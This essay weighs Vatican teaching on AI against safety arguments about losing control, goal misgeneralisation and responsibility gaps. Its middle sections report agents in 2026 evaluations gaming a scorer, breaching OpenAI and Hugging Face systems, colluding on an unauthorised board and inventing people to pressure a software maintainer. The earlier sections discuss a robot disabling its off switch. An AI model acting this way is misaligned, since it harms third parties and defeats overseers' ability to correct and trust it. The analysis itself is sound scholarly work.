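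The argument depends only on the fact that the coffee is less likely to arrive if the robot is off, which is true even if the robot is aware of nothing. Calling this a "reason" can mislead, because people have reasons in a fuller sense. A bookkeeper who has a reason to steal can weigh it, reject it and be ashamed of having considered it. If the argument required reasons of this kind, it would require something close to a moral agent. Omohundro's word "drives" can mislead in the same way. In the talk published as *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he compared these tendencies to human drives, though only as an analogy.

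*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an article on the website Human Progress, treats the analogy as the whole argument. It discusses the computer in the film *2001*, which kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and objects that people who expect this of real machines are treating them like evolved organisms. This objection doesn't apply to Russell's robot, which disables its switch so that it can fetch the coffee. The article's better objection is that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. If the instruction is "fetch the coffee unless someone tells you to stop", a robot that stops on request has not failed, and it gains nothing by disabling the switch. A deadline can have a similar effect. Once the letting company's repair agent had cleared the backlog on Friday, its task would have given it no reason to keep running on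 Saturday.

So the third premise is false for some goals. This doesn't defeat the argument, because the argument is only about "many" goals, and because developers who intend a conditional goal may still fail to train one into the system. That is an engineering problem, and assessing it doesn't require a theory of the soul.

The last two premises concern what a system can do and what people can do about it. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and say they assume nothing about consciousness or subjective states. They define even the word "deceptive" this way in their report. Whether people can stop a system depends partly on where its copies run and how soon somebody notices. People sometimes cannot stop a forest fire, even though it has no intentions.

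A Catholic can therefore hold that only human beings are moral agents and still accept all five premises of the argument. If anything, the claim about moral agency gives more reason to worry, because anyone who agrees with Leo XIV that AI systems have no moral conscience cannot rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise, as a decent person would, that it is wrong to disable its switch. A sceptical blog post from Utrecht University, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), summarises Omohundro's worry as the idea that for such systems the goal always justifies the means. That may be an exaggeration, but it is natural to worry about this if a system has goals and no conscience.

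In paragraph 12 of the note, the Vatican says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. A religious reader could reject the fourth premise by taking this to mean that no machine will ever plan well enough to get around its operators, but that is a prediction about performance, which the Vatican doesn't make. It calls AI's future capabilities "unpredictable" in paragraph 102. In paragraph 101 it says that researchers' warnings of an "existential risk" demand serious attention, although it considers misuse by malicious people the more immediate danger.

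### Losing control without a rebellion

The five premises describe a system that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how passive loss of control could spread through a whole society.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A government that lives on taxes from that labour has a motive to keep its citizens educated, and even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order. They cite states that live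 on oil money as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens.

AI could weaken people's control of society everywhere by replacing them as workers, officials and soldiers. Competition would be enough to cause this, without any conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to those "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems", and states to face the same pressure from rival states. People could not easily use their influence in one part of society to regain it in another. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone out of taxes on AI companies, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

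The letting company could lose control this way even if its software never sends a message at three in the morning. It lets the software decide which repairs are urgent, then which builders to hire, then what rents to charge. Each step works well and saves money. After ten years, nobody at the company knows a builder. The manager can still turn the software off, but if she does, 400 boilers and taps stay broken. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on software in the same way, regaining control is "extremely costly" in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report*, even though every machine can be turned off.

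Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are rich but have little say in what happens, and a worse one in which people cannot afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. They also mention extinction as plausible and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event, so there may never be a day when pressing an off switch would obviously help.

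This second route matters for the religious documents because it doesn't depend on AI being a moral agent or having goals of its own. According to Kulveit and colleagues, society can drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". So even if the Vatican were right that AI systems ultimately pursue only the goals people assign to them, people could still lose control by assigning one sensible goal after another.

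The Vatican comes close to this worry in paragraph 104 of *Antiqua et Nova*, which appeared in the same month as the paper. Referring to the world's resources, it writes that in some cases "humanity is increasingly ceding control of these resources to machines". As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people give control away rather than machines seizing it. But the Vatican doesn't explain why people do this or what it leads to. The sentence opens a passage on people's relationship with God, and in the next paragraph the Vatican warns against idolatry, saying that people who treat AI as something greater than themselves, with which to share their responsibilities, become enslaved to their own work.

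The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If people hand over control because they are too impressed by machines, they could stop by judging the machines more realistically. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the owner of the letting company may have no illusions about AI and still hand over the repairs, because her competitor has done so and charges less. The Vatican's word "ceding" suggests a freer choice than she has. But an account based on incentives can make the process sound as if nobody chooses it, although somebody signs the contract at each step. "Ceding" at least makes clear that a person hands over control.

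The gradual account has its own weak point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. But people who see their jobs and influence going may vote, strike or riot while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to shape politics and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, however, so the example supports them only if AI leaves voters less time to respond, or less leverage, than they had against tobacco companies.

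### The case for AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both routes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Calling AI a tool here is partly a prediction that people can keep control and partly a recommendation that they do, and it has nothing to do with conscience.

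They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system, and they have many ways to limit it besides approving every action. For example, engineers can give a program only the permissions its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold, and make its actions reversible. An agent that could read repair requests but not schedule jobs on other servers would have been easy to stop on Thursday.

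Narayanan and Kapoor also think that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with important tasks. If a robot was told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to handle minor tasks well before an organisation gives it important ones. A system that behaves well only until it has power would pass this test, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals.

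They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different because no measurement today could settle it.

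This is a serious case against the argument's last two premises, which are its most vulnerable. It is less convincing on deception, because good behaviour in small tasks is evidence about large tasks only if the system behaves the same way in both, and that is what is in doubt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that control is sufficient without alignment and that policymakers can give speculative risks a lower priority. The asteroid example supports the critics on the second claim as much as it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they waited for better measurements.

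Part of the case also rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They say control is much easier if this is right. The prediction deserves testing, because an operator is a poor safeguard if the AI can persuade them not to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

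Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the gradual route to loss of control, arguing that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to the self-driving car market, where the cautious company Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Kulveit and colleagues predict instead that careful companies will lose in the market.

Both can be right about different markets. A car crash is visible, and everyone knows whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor name social media as a field where market forces did not do enough, because its harms are so hard to trace to a product. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media than a car crash, since no single day brings a visible failure. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where the pressure to keep up with rivals may be greatest. They concede that if a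 person must approve every action, usually either the person approves without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins.

A shorter reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual change is also no reassurance when the feared loss of control is itself gradual. Another reply, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to defer most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive is formally still in control, because she can overrule the software whenever she likes. But if she has not done so for ten years and no longer knows what grounds she would have for doing so, it is hard to say how her company differs from the ones that Kulveit and colleagues are worried about.

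## Do AI systems pursue only the goals that people give them?

The argument that people could lose control of AI assumes that a system can learn a goal its developers did not intend. The Vatican seems to deny this in paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova*, where it writes that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

### What the Vatican wrote, and what Leo XIV has added

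Before making the claim about goals, the Vatican concedes that AI systems may learn without supervision and sometimes follow paths that people cannot reconstruct. After the claim, it adds that processes set up by designers and programmers govern these systems. In the next sentence, however, it says that as AI models get better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them, so that they serve human purposes, "may effectively diminish". It ends the paragraph by asking how to ensure that AI systems work for the good of people and not against them.

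The claim and the warning seem to conflict. If a system pursues only the goals people assign to it, they would seem to have all the control they need, since they could assign it different ones. The change of wording from "goals" to "purposes" may explain the apparent conflict, because a system can achieve its assigned goal while defeating the purpose behind it, as the letting company's agent did. The Vatican could be warning about cases like this, or it could be describing today's systems in the claim and future systems in the warning.

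The word "ultimately" is ambiguous. It could mean "in the end, whatever happens on the way", which is a prediction about behaviour, or "if you trace it back far enough", which is a remark about where goals come from. In paragraphs 3 and 8 of the note, the Vatican says that AI can produce solutions its programmers did not foresee. But a solution is a way of reaching a goal, so these passages don't show whether the goal itself can change.

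In *AI and the Vatican*, his commentary on the note, G. Tanzella-Nitti prefers the stronger reading. He writes that AI "does not pursue ends of its own" and carries out the ends people assign to it, even if it chooses new ways to achieve them. He compares AI to a high-speed train, which is much faster than a pedestrian but still needs somebody to decide where it should go. He reasons that AI cannot determine its own ends because only human beings are free and determine themselves. That inference fails for anything that acquires a tendency without choosing it, as the resistant bacteria do. Tanzella-Nitti also leaves out the note's warning about control, so his commentary makes the note sound more confident than it is.

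In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV prefaces his discussion of AI by cautioning that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone, including the people who design these systems, has only a limited understanding of how they work. He calls current systems more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. He writes that scientists still do not know basic things about what happens inside these systems, and he asks for more research as well as moral discernment.

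Leo's remarks weaken the grounds for denying that AI develops goals of its own, although he isn't saying that it does. Something cultivated can still turn out as planned, just as a gardener who sows carrots gets carrots without having designed them. But if nobody can read a system's goal from its inner workings, people have to infer it from what the system does, and they cannot watch the system in every situation.

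On 28 August 2026, Leo XIV told members of an international institute for the study of public administration that the speed of innovation in AI raises the question "whether it will be possible to control these machines in the future" (official text, *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, 2026). He also asked whether humankind risks becoming a victim of its own inventions.

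The second question has an older source, although this sounds like something a safety researcher would say. In paragraph 94 of the encyclical, Leo credits Paul VI with seeing that humanity could become a victim of its own achievements. Paul VI was talking about scientific and economic progress without moral progress. In the address, Leo turns immediately to the problem of people entrusting decisions about human life to machines, so he may have been thinking of people giving up control rather than machines escaping it.

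The Vatican's emphasis has shifted. In January 2025, its doctrinal note said that people assign AI its goals, and added that human control might diminish. By August 2026, Pope Leo had written an encyclical about AI that didn't repeat the claim about goals, and he was asking in public whether control would be possible at all. He has not withdrawn the claim, however, and a short speech to visitors would be an unusual way to correct a doctrinal note. Catholics can accept the claim without contradicting anything Leo has said, though those who doubt it can quote him in support.

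### Wanted, rewarded and learned

Giving a trained AI system a goal takes several steps, and something can go wrong at each. Developers start with an *intended goal*, such as a program that wins boat races. They translate it into a *training objective*, a score that a computer can calculate. Training then runs the program many times and adjusts it to make whatever tended to come before a high score more likely. The program's resulting *learned behaviour* may or may not match the intended goal.

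In the boat race, a real example described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. As in the repair case, the score was a poor measure of what people wanted. People who have worked under a sales target will recognize the problem and might expect a better score to solve it.

The agent that ran past the coin shows why a better score may not be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the score exactly matches the intended goal. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a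 wall. Everything else about the levels varied, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorise a route.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

During training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had always earned the same points. Call the reward for the coin R and an imaginary reward for reaching the end R′. As long as the two go together, even a perfect training score cannot be used to tell which one an agent has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it earns little of R in a new setting because it keeps acting competently in a way that looks like the pursuit of R′. The definition includes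 competence because an agent that kept falling into the first pit would also miss the coin, but nobody would conclude that it had a different goal. The formal version therefore requires that the agent's path be better explained by assuming it has some goal than by assuming it is an aimless mechanism.

The fault is easy to overlook because even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them on its way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

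Langosco and colleagues also ran a test with keys and chests, which bears on the fear that AI systems will collect resources they do not need. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, so when the test reversed that ratio, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

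| Game | What people wanted | What earned points | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finish the course | Collecting targets | Collect the same targets repeatedly |
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Getting the coin | Run to the right-hand end |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Opening chests | Collect every key, needed or not |

The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But somebody first has to suspect that the coin's position matters. That is not hard in a game with one coin, whereas nobody could list every coincidental pattern in the training of a system that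 writes software and answers email.

If an "assigned" goal is one that somebody wanted the system to pursue, CoinRun is a counterexample to the claim that AI systems pursue only assigned goals, because nobody wanted the agent to have the goal of running to the right. But CoinRun is a small game, and a defender of the Vatican's sentence could reasonably ask whether anything similar happens with systems that people use for serious work.

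### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", a bit of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, according to OpenAI's report of 26 August, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the agents' actions did not match the goals of their assigned tasks, and calls the incident evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

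Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of its agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. An unreleased internal model caused most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

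Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and expected the automatic scorer to reject flags that they had not obtained in the intended way. So they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

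OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at finding weaknesses in software, and gave them exercises that required them to submit flags. For days, many agents tried to get a good result from a scorer that did not exist in the form they expected. Training rewards something close to this, but nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to do it.

Some of the agents stopped working on their exercises, so they were not simply finding new ways to complete them. Their behavior is even harder to reconcile with the claim that AI systems pursue only the goals people give them. OpenAI reports that these agents began to gather access and information for the group instead. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". According to Greenblatt, agents also recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, who ended their own runs on purpose so that the others could learn something about the scorer.

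Other agents refused to join. One called what was happening on the board "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." The instructions for the exercise had not included refusing, either. Their earlier training presumably had something to do with it, and in this case most people would be glad that an agent did not pursue its assigned goal by every available means.

The numbers in this account are more reliable than the motives it attributes to the models. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its actions.

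In late July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with models from two companies, which suggests that the trouble isn't limited to one company's unreleased model. AISI was testing seven models on a computer-security challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, aimed at real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

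In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but that rate does not predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

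OpenAI says that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But this is the company's own assessment, and a model that improves on GPT-5.6 Sol could still sometimes go beyond its task.

### The reply that the agents were only doing their task

Much of the material for a reply comes from the people who investigated these incidents. AISI writes, "Fundamentally, the agent took these actions to complete the task it had been set". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls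 such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way that the wisher regrets. An agent that behaves this way may be dangerous, but its goal still comes from the person who set it.

People had also set up the tasks badly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible exercise, whose makers had not realised that the weakness in it could not be exploited. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that solving the challenge required going beyond it.

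OpenAI traces the rest to training. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents tried more and more often to cheat in complicated ways, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. So people had set impossible exercises, rewarded cheating and taught the agents to cooperate. The behaviour traces back to what people did, and the Vatican's word "ultimately" seems accurate.

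The reply is right about the history, and it explains much of what happened at AISI. A salesman who bribes an official to win a contract is pursuing his employer's goal, by means his employer may never have considered. But AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI doesn't attribute the breach solely to the badly framed exercises either. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

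The larger difficulty is that causing a goal is not the same as assigning it. A father who swears at other drivers may teach his daughter to swear. He is the cause of it, and perhaps he is to blame, but he never gave her the task of swearing. In the same way, the people who built the CoinRun levels caused the agent to run to the right without asking it to. (Whether people deserve blame for goals they cause in this way is a separate question.)

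If "assigned" covers everything that training produces, nothing a trained system does could count against the claim that AI systems pursue only the goals humans assign to them. But the claim would no longer be reassuring. It would be true even of a system that copied itself to computers around the world and whose copies nobody could delete, because humans had trained that system and so, by this definition, had assigned its goal.

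The reply is more useful as practical advice. If badly framed tasks and loose conditions produce this behaviour, people can frame tasks better and tighten the conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, which is strong evidence that the setting matters. But people may not always be able to frame a task well. The makers of ExploitGym did not know that some of their exercises were impossible, and the letting company will not know in advance which of its 400 requests is for a boiler part that nobody makes any more.

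### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that AI systems pursue only the goals people give them holds as a statement about where these systems' goals came from. OpenAI, for example, could find a human decision behind each pattern it identified. The claim also holds as a rough description of what usually happens. AISI recorded no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, even under conditions chosen to bring out what the models could do.

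The claim that AI systems pursue only the goals people give them is false if it means that a system is guaranteed to pursue what its makers or users intended. CoinRun is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove a guarantee. Tanzella-Nitti's version differs slightly because it allows AI to choose new ways to reach the ends people assign. The agents that, so to speak, bribed and bluffed could fit that description. Those that abandoned their own exercises to work for the group fit it badly, although they were arguably still looking for a trick that would help everyone, including themselves. The agents that ended their own runs for the sake of the others don't fit it at all.

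The sentence in *Antiqua et Nova* is true if "ultimately" refers to where goals come from. The warning after it then makes sense too, because people can start a learning process without being able to determine where it leads. But on this reading, the sentence doesn't contradict the safety researchers, so nobody can use it to show that their worries are unfounded.

The Vatican says in paragraph 45 that it is essential to identify the objectives given to AI systems. In light of paragraph 98 of the encyclical, one would also have to identify the objectives that the systems have actually learned, which is harder. The letting company can find the objective it gave by rereading its instruction to clear the backlog by Friday. To find out what the agent pursues, the company has to try it on ten requests and check what happens to the flats, and it will still not know what the agent would do with other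 requests.

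## Who is responsible when an AI system does what nobody intended?

Suppose the letting company had tried its repair agent on ten requests, found nothing wrong, and set it to work on the other 390, where it injured a tenant. Most people would want to know whether the company could have foreseen the injury. We usually blame someone for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and could have acted differently. Loss of control takes away the ability to act differently, and often the knowledge too, since a system that people understood well would rarely surprise them. So the less control people have over a system, the harder it seems to find anyone to blame. If that is right, the non-transfer rule, which forbids people to shift their responsibility onto a machine, has nobody to apply to in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

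### A lift, a robot dog and a bomber

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this puzzle in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. The user of an ordinary machine meets these conditions because the manual describes what the machine will do. Anyone who uses it as described is in control and is responsible for the result. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

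Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory undermine this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so their designers have to let them make errors. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control over a machine to bear responsibility for what it does, and he calls these cases the *responsibility gap*. He thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

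In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But the manufacturer's responsibility probably matters most to the executive, who cares less about who was steering the lift than about who installed one that experiments on its passengers when a slower lift would have got him to his meeting.

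Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who could be tried for the war crime. If the programmers warned their customers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. He also thinks that the more a system makes its own choices, the less its makers are responsible for them, just as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home.

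The next candidate for blame is the commander. If the aircraft were merely unpredictable, Sparrow would treat it like long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target and whose commander answers for the decision to fire. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for a choice outside the commander's control. Putting the machine on trial would achieve nothing, because people cannot punish something that does not suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for any adult to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He believes that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons in war is wrong. Matthias starts from much the same premises about machines that act on their own, but thinks we cannot do without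 them.

One reply to the step about the commander is that he chooses whether the aircraft takes off, even though he doesn't choose the target. He therefore controls whether the prisoners are put at risk, even if he doesn't control the bombing itself, and people often blame one another on that basis. For example, they would blame a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground, even though he didn't choose which child it bites. Sparrow's own comparison suggests the same thing. Most people blame an adult who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old more than one who gives it to a grown man, because it is harder to vouch for what a child will do.

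### Four gaps or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias and Sparrow discuss only one kind of responsibility, *culpability*, or deserving blame for a wrong. AI can also weaken people's ability to explain their reasons to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient how the software arrived at her diagnosis. It can weaken the duty of officials to justify their decisions in public, as when an agency buys software from a private firm that will not say how the software works. And it can weaken what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm. Their example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her job is to give customers more comfort and that any damage to their privacy is somebody else's concern.

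These gaps have different causes and need different solutions. The manager knows what her product does and could change it, but nobody has taught her that she ought to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large organisations produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to what a ministry or a bank does. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands.

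The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as engineers can make it and nobody bears an unfair share. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is still in dispute.

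Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out his argument as a dilemma. Either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, so there is no gap, or we can't, and then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone be. Tigard is right that some demands for blame are mistaken, as when a healthy branch falls on a parked car. But the second half of his dilemma describes the situation Matthias was worried about, and telling an injured tenant that her demand for blame is mistaken will do little to console her.

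Tigard's positive view is more helpful. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices. People can extend these to new cases by taking measures against designers or users afterwards, or by changing how they deal with the machine. *Find the Gap* agrees that lapses in knowledge and control are routine among people. If such lapses were enough to remove responsibility, people would be responsible for very little.

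Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, argue that the dispute depends on whether anyone can tell a machine's foreseeable mistakes from its unforeseeable ones. They imagine a spam filter that blocks an email reporting a child's positive HIV test, so the parents never start treatment and the child dies. A neural network begins with random numbers and learns from random batches of data, and no one fully understands the result. Søgaard and Stamatiou infer that developers cannot sort its errors in advance, and so must be responsible for either all of them or none. But they think the same is true of human actions, so machines introduce nothing new.

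One proposed standard, which counts an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability, is too strict. By that standard, a drunk driver cannot foresee an accident, because he will very likely get home. He also doesn't need to know whom he might hit to foresee that he might hit someone. Similarly, the maker of a spam filter knows that it will sometimes block an important message, even if she cannot say which, and that is enough to give her a reason to warn hospitals not to rely on email.

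### The drunk driver, the helmsman and the ox

Paragraph 1735 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church lists things that can reduce or cancel a person's responsibility, including ignorance, inadvertence, duress and fear. But under paragraph 1736, an action can be *indirectly voluntary* if it results from negligence about something the person should have known or done, such as an accident caused by ignorance of the traffic laws. Paragraph 1737 adds that a bad effect nobody wanted counts against a person only if it was foreseeable and she could have avoided it, as when a drunk driver kills someone.

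The drunk driver, like the man who skipped the brake service, may have no control at the moment of the collision. But he could have foreseen the danger and avoided it a few hours earlier, before he got drunk.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian behind much of this teaching, argued that something can be voluntary even if the person does nothing (*Summa Theologiae* I-II, question 6, article 3). His example is a ship that sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering. Aquinas attributes the sinking to the helmsman only if he could have steered and ought to have. If he was unable to steer, or if nobody had entrusted the helm to him, he is not to blame, even though his steering would have saved the ship.

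This is useful for AI because it separates the question of who had the job from the question of who was able to do it, which people tend to confuse after an accident. Being unable to steer may excuse a helmsman, but not if he threw the tiller overboard on leaving port. Aquinas's short article doesn't discuss that case, but the conclusion follows if the drunk driver has no excuse for his slow reactions. By the same reasoning, a company that has lost control of its agent has no excuse if it released the agent without a working way to stop it.

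In question 20, article 5 of the same part, Aquinas argues that foreseen consequences make an action better or worse. If a person thinks that many evils may follow from her action and goes ahead anyway, her will is more disordered. Unforeseen consequences also count if they follow from the nature of the action and occur in most cases, but not if they follow by accident and seldom occur.

The oldest text is Exodus 21:28–32, a law about oxen that gore people to death. The people must stone the ox, but its owner is not liable. If the ox was in the habit of goring, and its owner had been told and did not keep it in, he too must die, unless he is allowed to pay a ransom. The penalties are outdated, and the passage prices a slave's life at thirty shekels, but its treatment of fault has held up better. The ox does the same thing in both cases and the owner is absent each time, but he is liable when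 he has been warned and has failed to keep the ox in.

### What a warning changes

All of these texts trace the blame to an earlier choice, so what people knew when they made that choice matters a great deal. Published warnings can therefore make someone responsible for a harm that would otherwise have been nobody's fault.

For Aquinas, an unforeseen harm makes an act worse only if such acts cause it in most cases. In the British government's tests of July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Before anyone had measured this, a company whose agent attacked a stranger's server could have argued that the attack was rare and unforeseen, and so did not make the decision to run the agent any worse. Once the company has read the figures, it can no longer call the attack unforeseen. Aquinas requires only that the person think evils *may* follow, so it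 would not help the company that 92 per cent of the runs went well.

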